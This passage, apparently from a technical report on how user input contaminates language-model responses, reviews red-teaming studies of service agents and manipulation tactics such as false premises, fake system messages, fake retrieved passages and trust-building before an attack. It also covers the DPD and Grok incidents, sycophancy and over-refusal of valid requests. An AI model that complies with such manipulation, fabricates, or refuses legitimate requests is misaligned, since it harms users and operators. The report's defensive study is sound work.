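Abbas and Xu tested identity claims by telling ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of their developers. All five declined to accept this without evidence. The user then asked each model to devise a test of the claim. Claude refused, on the grounds that it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote some questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the user's answers and accepted the user as a developer. The researchers had prepared those answers in advance, largely from public technical information.

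The models had recognised at the start that they couldn't verify the claim, and they still couldn't, because the prompt had since gained only their own questions and the user's replies. Accepting the claim had little practical effect, though. Qwen and Mistral said that it brought no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal server names or passwords, although it now claimed to see internal settings for which there was no evidence. The study covered only a few conversations, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

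An application can make manipulation easier by leaving the model unsure who wrote the text it is reading. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models as evaluators of job applications, with rules about which users could influence the outcome. When an unauthorised user who wasn't posing as anyone else asked for a candidate to be shortlisted, and the prompt didn't mark where the request came from, the evaluators complied 65% of the time.

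### Hostile customers and service agents

A bookshop's assistant has to enforce the developer's rules as well as the provider's, and it can act on what users tell it. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar assistant, an airline's service agent with written policies and tools for changing bookings. A second model played a customer who wanted something the policy forbade, in 20 scenarios run four times each. The results below are for GPT-4o in both roles.

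| Customer's approach | Successful runs out of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned manipulation, with knowledge of the policy | 56 | 70% |
| Emotional appeals | 40 | 50% |
| Direct prompt injection | 38 | 47.5% |
| Insistent repetition | 38 | 47.5% |
| Plain request | 34 | 42.5% |
| Well-known stock jailbreak | 28 | 35% |

An explicit attempt to override the agent's instructions succeeded in only four more runs than a plain request, and the stock jailbreak succeeded less often than the plain request. The attack that planned its deception relied mainly on false premises, such as a claim to have bought insurance, and on leaving out facts that would have disqualified the request. When Nakash and colleagues removed the planning component, the success rate fell to 46.6%, close to the rate for a plain request.

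Repeated attempts helped less than the 70% success rate per run might suggest. If the four runs of each scenario had been independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one would have succeeded in about 99% of scenarios. In fact, at least one succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, and all four failed in the other three. In a retail version, where the agent had to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions, the planned attack succeeded against GPT-4o in only 2.5% of runs. A required check with its own tool seems to have been easier to enforce than a policy that depended on the customer's story.

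GPT-4o dates from 2024. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four newer agents, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, at a fictional bank, and they withstood between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks. The agents did better against open manipulation, such as false authority, urgency and sympathy, where each withstood between six and eight of nine attacks. Each withstood only one or two of the nine attempts to move money on behalf of criminals. Those requests can resemble ordinary transfers, so the agent has to notice that the customer's explanation makes them suspicious. The results are preliminary, with one run per attack and another model as the only judge.

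*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested a retail agent that had 33 tools and a written policy with a simulated customer. Unlike the airline's dishonest passenger, this customer had never seen the policy. GPT-5.6-SOL played the customer and adapted to the agent's replies, trying tactics such as urgency, claims that a previous employee had approved the request, and demands for a manager. In one scenario, the customer returns a gift and asks for the refund as a new gift card, sent to an address not listed on the account.

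| Agent | No prescribed tactics | Gradual escalation | Full set of tactics | Full set, after an honest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 14.5% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 22.2% | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 24.8% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 34.6% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

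These failure rates overstate how often manipulation produced a forbidden action. If every tactic fails, the simulated customer asks for something the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. Refusing this request, perhaps because the agent now distrusts the customer, is also bad for a shop and also counts as a failure.

Without prescribed tactics, the customer caused a failure in 12% to 29% of conversations. Gradual escalation did only slightly better on average, far below the 84% to 94% reported for it against models asked for harmful content. The gap shows how much a success rate depends on the attacker's goal and the target system. It doesn't measure progress, because those experiments used different models and goals. A story and tactics written for the particular request worked better against every agent than either approach did.

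In the attacks in the last column of the table, the customer first completes an honest, unrelated piece of business in the same conversation, such as naming a registered person to collect an order. This raised the average failure rate from 39% to 56%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to trust built up by the first task. They also tested whether the longer conversation could explain it. For Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.6-SOL, the average failure rate was 57.2% with the honest task and 39.9% in attacks of similar length without one. Another possible explanation was that the policy was too far back in the prompt to have much effect. Sending the whole policy again just before the attack made no useful difference for GPT-5.6-SOL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose combined failure rate was 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it.

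"Trust" may be too human a word for this effect. A history in which the agent has just helped this customer could make further help a more likely continuation, much as the easier chemistry question did in the persuasion experiment. Whatever the explanation, adding the honest exchange to the prompt made the agents more vulnerable to the attack that followed, even though the exchange would pass any inspection by itself.

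## Toxic input: abuse, hateful text and requests for it

*Toxic input* is user text that is abusive or hateful, or that asks for such material. It can spoil a response even if nobody is attacking the application. For example, a customer who is furious about a torn atlas may swear at the bookshop's assistant without wanting to override its rules.

Abuse in a message can carry over into the response in three ways. In *continuation*, the model adds more abuse, because in its training text one insult is often followed by others. In *mirroring*, the model writes its own reply but adopts the user's tone. Chat models also do this with harmless messages, answering a casual question casually, and some developers ask for it. In *reproduction*, the model translates hateful text, corrects its spelling or performs some other neutral task on it.

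A user can also ask the model outright to write abuse. The model's training to follow instructions then conflicts with its training to refuse and with the developer's rules.

Continuing a user's toxic text is mainly a problem for base models and for applications that complete text, such as autocomplete. In a chat, the role tags make the model more likely to reply to a rant than to continue it.

### When repeating abuse is correct

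A forum moderator might paste in a threat written in Polish and ask for an English translation. If the model softens the threat, the moderator may leave a dangerous post up. Another user might paste in his own clumsy racist post and ask for a more fluent version. A faithful rewrite would make the abuse more effective.

Both outputs contain hateful words, so they can't be judged by the words alone. It matters more whether the model has added anything to the abuse, such as fluency or a new target, and who will read the result. But a harasser might also want an exact translation so he can threaten someone in her own language, and if his request were worded the same as the moderator's, the model couldn't tell them apart.

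The developer at least knows what the application is for and can explain it in the system prompt. A moderation tool's prompt, for example, can say that users will paste in abuse and need accurate translations. If the bookshop's staff use an assistant to summarise complaints, by contrast, a good summary can report that a customer insulted a colleague without repeating the insult.

Judging messages by their words can also class harmless ones as toxic. Hogg (2025) reports in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* that the British bank's chatbot treated part of the bank's name as bad language.

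### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how models without chat training continue text of varying toxicity. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and gave the models the first half, which averaged about 12 tokens. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each first half, up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored every text for how likely it was to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

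The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation among 25 continuations. CTRL starts from a code for the kind of text wanted, and the researchers ran it with two codes.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% | 40 |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% | 37 |
| CTRL, web text code | 85% | 50% | 35 |
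| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 82% | 44% | 38 |

Toxic prompts made toxic output much more common, but about half of the non-toxic prompts also produced some. The rates look high partly because each prompt got 25 continuations, and a single toxic one was enough to count. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, an 8% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce GPT-3's 87% rate for toxic prompts.

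The two CTRL rows are an early test of whether harmless text protects the rest of the prompt. When the researchers gave CTRL only a code, the Wikipedia code led to much less toxic text than the web code. When the prompt also contained a toxic half-sentence, the gap was only three points. Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to recognise a label meaning "non-toxic". Putting that label in front of every prompt reduced the failure rate on toxic prompts from 88% to 84%. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text worked far better, reducing the rate to 59%. But a one-token label is a much weaker safeguard than a 600-token system prompt, and nobody had trained these models to obey a developer.

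*GLaM* (2021), which introduced a later model, used the same dataset and found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. In the original human-written sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08). Part of this contrast arises because Gehman and colleagues deliberately included many toxic sentences, and a toxic sentence with a mild first half usually has a toxic second half.

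### Models trained to refuse

Chat training reduces this effect. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes PolygloToxicityPrompts, a successor to the dataset, with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Models trained to follow instructions and to match people's preferences produced less toxic text than base models, and the choice of preference-training method made little difference.

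Researchers often test newer models on the hardest cases. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a study of ways to make models less toxic, used about 1,200 challenging prompts from the 2020 dataset and about 1,500 English prompts highly likely to trigger toxic output from its successor. It favoured the successor's longer prompts because they can draw out toxic text more effectively. Results on such prompts are useful for comparing methods, but they overstate how often an ordinary user would see abuse.

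The user's language can also affect whether a model refuses. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sorts the risks by whether a message mixes languages, mixes scripts, or passes through translation, and whether the harm depends on local culture. A model trained mainly on English may treat a phrase as harmless when it is a grave insult in one country. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tries to extend refusals across 12 languages. It starts with versions of Llama 3.1 that have had their ability to refuse removed, so its baseline describes those altered models rather than the ones most people use.

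*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests requests as well as continuation. It has models take part in toxic conversations, write toxic tweets and fill in the blanks in hateful statements, all in Singapore's low-resource languages. For the first two tasks, it counts a response as hateful if it "contains or promotes" toxic language directed at a protected group. This rule is sensible for tweets, but it would count the moderator's accurate translation as hateful. GPT-4o mini was both a tested model and the judge, which could bias the comparison if it is lenient towards its own style.

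For longer conversations, the best evidence is still the persuasion experiments in the previous section, but those users were trying to change the model's responses through persistence. Much less is known about what happens when a customer is abusive for twenty messages without that aim, which is probably more common for a support assistant.

### DPD's chatbot swears on request

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using the delivery company DPD's chatbot to look for a missing parcel. It couldn't put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about its own failings, which it wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot said it wasn't allowed to swear but did so anyway when Beauchamp asked. It promised to be "as helpful as possible, even if it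 means swearing".

By the developer's standard, Beauchamp's request contaminated the prompt, since a question about a parcel would almost certainly not have made the chatbot swear. He didn't need a false identity or an elaborate story. If the chatbot described its rules accurately, the prompt contained a rule against swearing and the model prioritized helpfulness over it. But models sometimes make up rules when asked about them, and DPD did not publish the prompt.

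DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. This suggests that the same request might not have made the chatbot swear before the update. If so, the swearing required both the request and the update, and the swap test detects only the role of the request because it leaves the developer's components unchanged.

### Grok and the tone of the thread

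The same question came up in a more serious case on 8 July 2025, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Users of the social network X can bring Grok into a public thread by tagging it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update late the night before, which it said had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

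xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its account. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." A third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

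Any developer might write the line about tone. The bookshop could use it to make its assistant formal with formal customers and relaxed with relaxed ones. A polite question would get a polite answer, so the line is benign as this report defines the word. In a hateful thread, the same line tells the model to be hateful. If xAI's account is right, the line had roughly this effect:

| Instructions | Ordinary thread | Hateful thread |
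|---|---|---|
| Without the tone line | Acceptable reply | Acceptable reply or refusal |
| With the tone line | Acceptable reply | Hateful reply |

The swap test compares the two replies in the bottom row and identifies the hateful text as the contaminant. xAI compared the two replies in the right-hand column and identified the instruction instead. Both can be correct because the hateful reply required both the text and the instruction.

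Benign components therefore differ in how they affect the response to hostile messages. Some make a toxic response less likely, some make no difference, and some let the user's toxicity carry over into the response. A developer can't tell which effect an instruction has by reading it or trying it on polite customers, and has to test it with abusive messages too.

The case is an imperfect illustration. The line about causing offence is less innocuous than the one about tone, and xAI had an interest in blaming stray instructions rather than its model. Threads on X also contain posts by many people. If someone other than the user who tagged Grok wrote the hateful posts, they reached Grok as retrieved text, and replacing only that user's message might not have helped.

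### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough to get such images, and that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Many of the original photographs were ordinary, and the harmful part of the input was the request, unlike in the translation example, where the task was neutral and the material was harmful.

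The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users stated in their requests that the subjects had not consented.

The user's message was the contaminant, since an ordinary request to brighten the background would have produced an acceptable picture. But Grok's own instructions may have contributed, as they had in July. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), Le Fil IA's French summary of a Wired report, describes safety instructions cited in the complaints. The instructions told Grok to presume good faith and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply a minor. Presuming good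 faith is reasonable with most people who want a photograph edited, but it removes a reason to refuse the others.

### Who is responsible for the images

X put the responsibility on users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its Safety account warned in early January 2026 that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. In lawsuits brought by people in Wisconsin, Tennessee and California, xAI has similarly argued that users, not the company, generated the depictions, Hutchinson reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026).

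In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, a South Carolina man it accuses of using the model to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. xAI alleges that the man engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. A court could accept that claim and still find the company at fault for images that other users obtained by simply asking.

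Regulators have mostly asked whether X foresaw the risk and limited it. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar one into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

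Users can be held responsible as well as the platform. Ofcom (2026) noted that from 6 February it would be unlawful in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to request one, while X's own duties continued to apply. Ofcom also said that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, so it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry into how xAI developed Grok and whether it had appropriate safeguards.

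Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and aims to publish another update by the end of 2026. X said in January that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

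French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a criminal investigation into both Grok's Holocaust denial and its sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In May, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that investigating judges had taken charge. The prosecutor has asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

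Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge refused in September to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images or to transfer it to Texas. A claim at the High Court in London also tests whether a developer is liable for what its users make.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

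## False input: untrue premises and invented details

A customer can mislead the bookshop's assistant even if he is polite and doesn't try to override its rules. Suppose the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, and he writes, "Since you accept returns for a year, where do I send the atlas I bought last winter?" His question is *false input*, user text that asserts something untrue, which the model may accept and build on. If the assistant gives him an address and tells him he is still in time, its response fails the standard of truth.

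### Why a model builds on a falsehood

The customer assumes that the shop accepts returns for a year and asks about something else. In most of the text that models learn from, a question about where to send something gets an address, and a question about why something happened gets reasons. Objections to the question itself are less common.

Chat training can strengthen this tendency. Providers train their models to give responses that people rate highly, and people tend to like responses that help them and agree with them. This can teach a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as going along with a premise that the model demonstrably knows is false.

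The assistant is usually right to accept what users say, though. It can't see the atlas, and it would be useless if it demanded proof that the cover was torn. Much of what customers tell it is about their own purchases, and often nothing else in the final prompt confirms or contradicts what they say.

Except for claims about the user's own identity or rights, how easily a model can catch a falsehood depends on what information it has to check against. The claim that Kyoto is the capital of Japan contradicts what the model learned in training, but the model has no way to check whether the atlas smelled of smoke when it arrived. It can check the claim about returns only if a retrieved passage states the shop's policy, which it never learned in training. A user can also supply false evidence, such as an invented study, which may make the model less likely to rely on what it learned.

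### Drugs with two names

Chen and colleagues tested falsehoods that the models had the knowledge to reject, using drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. In their example, a patient asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The question has no true answer because Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, which the patient doesn't know.

The researchers gave five models requests that treated one drug as two different drugs, using 50 pairs of names. They had already found that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the results. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused the most, but only 21.

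The models refused much more often when the prompt was changed. When the prompt told them that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When it also included a cue about the matching names, each refused 47 and correctly explained why. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, also became more likely to refuse, but in 33 cases it didn't give the right reason, so a patient wouldn't have learned that the two drugs were the same.

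Telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse raised their refusal rate from zero to more than 60%, even though it gave them no information about drugs. This suggests that they had complied partly because they treated the request as an order, not because the falsehood had misled them. All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and, unlike many newer models, none of them works through a problem before answering.

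### Tests and symptoms that do not exist

A model that has learned that Tylenol is acetaminophen can check a request against that fact, but it has no such fact about a laboratory test that somebody has just made up. The only sign that the test is fake is its unfamiliar name, and a real test that is new or rare may be unfamiliar too.

In 2025, researchers led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote medical questions about fictional patients and put one invented disease, symptom or test in each question. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that there were 300 questions and that one of the inventions was a blood test for "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots gave false information between 50% and 82% of the time. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the chatbots often expanded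 on the invented detail and confidently explained conditions that don't exist.

The researchers then added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate, and errors fell by nearly half. Halving every chatbot's error rate exactly would still have left rates of 25% to 41%. The warning is harmless and gives the rest of the prompt some protection. Unlike the cue about drug names, it doesn't mention any particular fact, so a developer can write it without knowing what users will get wrong.

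The same group retested the problem on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). A vendor's summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, gives a failure rate of 65% without mitigation and 7.67% with it, which would match 195 and 23 failures on 300 questions. If the summary is accurate, GPT-5 was about as easy to mislead as the earlier chatbots when it had no warning, but a warning helped it far more.

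A newer test shows how much the results depend on which errors researchers count. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a bracket system or a measurement index. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported element, most often a citation that the researchers couldn't verify.

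That figure is of little use for measuring the effect of users' falsehoods. Only 225 of the responses were to questions containing an invented element, so at least 224 of the 275 responses to ordinary questions must also have contained something unsupported. By the swap test, a user's false detail isn't the cause of an error if an ordinary question would also have produced it.

The narrower categories are more useful. In 98 responses, a model described a nonexistent product at length without expressing any doubt. This category applied only to questions with an invented element, so the rate is 98 out of 225, or 44%. In 65 responses, the errors could have changed a patient's treatment. If all 65 were answers to questions with an invented element, the rate for those questions was 29%. The models differed little on these serious errors and tended to make them on the same questions, so the wording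 seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

These tests used different questions and counted different errors, so their results don't show a trend. Allaf and Ozcan collected the models' responses in May and June 2026. One of the models was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but invented details misled every model they tested, including one of Anthropic's most capable from late 2025.

### What a liar gains

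*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of how researchers test medical models, classifies the Mount Sinai experiment as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair objection to using the 50% to 82% range as an estimate for honest patients, who rarely invent blood tests. It is weaker when applied to malicious users, who misrepresent things on purpose.

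A user who invents a blood test result knows it is false, so the chatbot's explanation of it won't deceive him. To gain from the lie, he has to use it to get a transaction or show the chatbot's answer to other people. The simulated airline passenger who lied about having insurance wanted a transaction.

A malicious user who wants an audience can exploit the assistant's brand. Suppose he gets a hospital's chatbot to explain a dangerous treatment by asking a question that takes its benefits for granted. He can then post a screenshot of the reply without the question. People who would distrust the claim from a stranger may believe it from a hospital. Faking the screenshot would be easier, but a real reply is in the hospital's own logs, so the hospital can't truthfully deny it as it could a fake. The screenshot may spread before the hospital can explain what the user typed.

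A user can also ask for false material to distribute elsewhere. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that all seven models tested were substantially vulnerable to requests for medical disinformation. Such a user asks for the model's help rather than deceiving it, and the response can be harmful as well as false.

### One falsehood, presented five ways

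In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) presented the same falsehoods to the model in different ways. The ten false claims ranged from "1 + 1 = 1" to a wrong account of the causes of the First World War. In each 15-turn conversation, the system prompt asked for accurate and honest answers, and the first four turns established the truth. The falsehood arrived at turn 5, and ten more questions on the topic followed.

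The table gives the share of responses from turn 5 onwards that affirmed the falsehood or built on it. Each percentage covers 1,100 responses.

| How the falsehood arrived | GPT-5.4 Mini | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the model's own earlier reply | 0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| A flawed argument that the user attributes to the model | 0% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| A new peer-reviewed paper that the user claims to be reading | 0% | 8.0% | 23.5% |
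| A passage made to look like retrieved text | 0% | 15.8% | 68.2% |
| An order made to look like a system message | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |

An ordinary user couldn't plant a falsehood in the model's earlier reply, because that requires access to the stored history. The flawed argument and the invented paper are plain false input. Giovanny and colleagues describe the fake passage and the fake order as coming from the system, but their published prompts put both in the same turn as the question, so a user could type them. Both combine a falsehood with the kind of imitation used in manipulative input.

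The fake order is also poor evidence that a model has been misled, because a model that treats the falsehood as true may only be following the order's instruction to do so as an exercise.

A user who merely asserted something false therefore had limited success. Even Gemini's 23.5% for the invented paper is uncertain, because the prompt asked for a "revised answer", which encourages the model to change its answer, and the main experiment used settings that always pick the most likely token. When the researchers allowed some randomness and repeated the test on two of the ten claims, Gemini rejected the invented paper every time, though they ran only six conversations at each of two settings.

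GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a falsehood, but a related test suggests that its resistance has limits. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a much shorter conversation with the falsehood in its history and demanded only an answer. For 1 + 1, the probability of the correct token fell from nearly 100% to about 44% (a drop of 0.83 in log-probability), and the model answered "1". It still answered correctly in the other four subjects, including the capital of Japan and the formula for water.

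### How long a falsehood lasts

At turn 15, a falsehood from turn 5 is still in the prompt. Gemini adopted the falsehood at least once in 264 of its 500 conversations, and in 69 of those (26%) it never returned to the truth. Excluding conversations with the fake order, it never returned in 29 of 164 (18%). GLM failed to return in only 10 of 182 conversations. Both models relapsed in more than 80% of the conversations where they had returned to the truth. The fake passage and the fake order account for about 86% of each model's false responses, so these counts are weak evidence about plain assertions.

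Some kinds of planted material last longer than others. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B rejected the planted claim that Lyon is the capital of France at every turn tested. A planted preference, such as always recommending Python, and a planted instruction both still shaped the response in all ten runs after ten turns. A planted sign-off style faded from nine runs to one. Wang suggests that the model can use its own knowledge of France to reject the false claim, but has no similar basis for rejecting a preference.

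Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and other small models behaved differently. In a 20-turn version of the test, GPT-4o mini never adopted the false fact. Two Qwen2.5 coding models didn't adopt it at first, but by turn 20 they did in all five runs. Wang also planted the material through system prompts, tools and response policies rather than the user's message, so the results aren't examples of user contamination. A user's own words might lose their effect sooner.

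If Wang's explanation is right, the bookshop's assistant could still be relying on a customer's claim that his atlas smelled of smoke long after he made it. Like a planted preference, the claim contradicts nothing the model has learned.

### Whether retrieved facts correct the user

The bookshop's application adds 900 tokens of policy to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely only on its training. If that text includes the 30-day limit, the model can use it to correct the customer. This is perhaps the strongest example in support of the view that harmless components protect the whole prompt.

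Putting the truth in the prompt helps. In the drug experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused about 50% more requests when the prompt included the cue about the names as well as permission to refuse. Smaller models gained less from the cue. Chen and colleagues conclude that stating the fact is not enough for less capable models, which may fail to apply it to the request.

Giovanny and colleagues made the user's message conflict more directly with the rest of the prompt. The system prompt included an instruction to be accurate, and in every presentation except the one that altered the model's earlier reply, the history contained the correct fact just before the user's false message. Everything except the user's message was harmless and true, and this was enough to keep GPT-5.4 Mini from adopting the falsehood. But Gemini adopted it in about two-thirds of its responses when the user's message contained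 a fake retrieved passage.

Retrieval is useful because the model relies on retrieved text, so a dishonest user can exploit that reliance by making his own words look retrieved. With Gemini, the fake passage succeeded 45 percentage points more often than the invented paper, although both cited an academic journal. Part of the gap may come from a marker in the passage that imitated a system notice.

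Both experiments used facts that the models had already learned in training, so neither isolates the effect of a retrieved document. The bookshop's model has no prior knowledge of the returns policy. This should make the customer's false claim easier to correct, but it also leaves the policy passage without support from training. The model's answer may therefore depend on how the claim and the passage are labelled and worded.

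Retrieval also has to find the right passage, and the application searches with the customer's own words. If a customer wrongly assumes that the shop accepts returns for a year and asks where to send one, the search might find the shop's address and miss the time limit. Invented details are harder to check, because there is unlikely to be a document stating that serum neurostatin doesn't exist. The search may return nothing, or a page about a real test with a similar name, and the model then has to recognise that the missing evidence matters.

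Finally, the passage has to be correct. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test in which models must choose between a genuine clinical guideline and an altered copy. A model that chose the altered copy would be following a bad source, and users normally can't edit the application's sources.

### Doubting true statements

A developer can make the assistant more sceptical, but most customers tell the truth, and a sceptical assistant may reject true statements that look false to it. For example, a customer might mention that a publisher has closed or that a drug has a new warning. If the change came after the model's training ended, the customer's statement will conflict with what the model learned.

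Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests paired with refusals. They tested both models on 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. Of 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with only 12.

Chen and colleagues don't consider these refusals excessive, because the models explained that the requests might be unrealistic. But an explanation is little help to someone whose request was valid, and a support assistant that turned away five or eight of every 20 such people would have a serious fault. If 1,000 customers each stated a fact and ten were wrong, an assistant that caught all ten but doubted a quarter of the others would wrongly challenge about 250 people. Each model was tested on only 20 requests, so the true rate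 could be much lower or higher than a quarter.

The assistant can sometimes answer without deciding whether to believe the customer. It can tell the man with the atlas that the shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase and ask for his order number. This reply corrects him if he is wrong and does no harm if the shop has granted him an exception.

Tests that contain only false claims can't detect whether a model doubts users too much. GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect score in the 15-turn experiment, but a model that rejected every user correction, true or false, would have scored just as well.

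## Whether role labels and delimiters keep the user's text apart

In the last three sections, users spoiled responses by typing into prompts that were otherwise harmless. A developer could accept that evidence and still argue that a well-built prompt usually protects itself:

1. Role tags and other delimiters keep the user's text separate from the rest of the prompt.
2. When the user's text conflicts with the developer's instructions, the developer's instructions prevail.
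3. The benign majority of the prompt outweighs one bad part.

Therefore, benign surroundings lead to a benign response.

A model can't reliably put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's unless it can tell them apart. Keeping the user's text separate could mean either of two things. One is that no user can type something the software converts into a genuine role tag, which engineers can guarantee. The other is that the model treats everything under the user tag as the user's words, however the user writes them, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that in a chat model.

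### How databases keep commands and data apart

Suppose the bookshop's website has a search box, and its program searches a database for titles that match what the customer typed. A careless programmer builds the database command as a single string, with the customer's words inserted between quotation marks. The database parses the whole string, so a quotation mark in the customer's words ends the title early, and the text after it is read as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, and it can let a customer read or change the shop's records.

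A *parameterised query* prevents this by fixing what the command will do before adding the customer's words. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the title, and the database parses it. The customer's words then go into the placeholder as a value. The database never parses this value as a command, so if a customer types a command, the database searches for a book with that title.

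The bookshop's assistant works differently. The application sends the system prompt and the customer's message in separate fields, but the provider's software joins them before the model reads them. The model also has no stage that fixes the meaning of the developer's instructions before the customer's words can have any effect.

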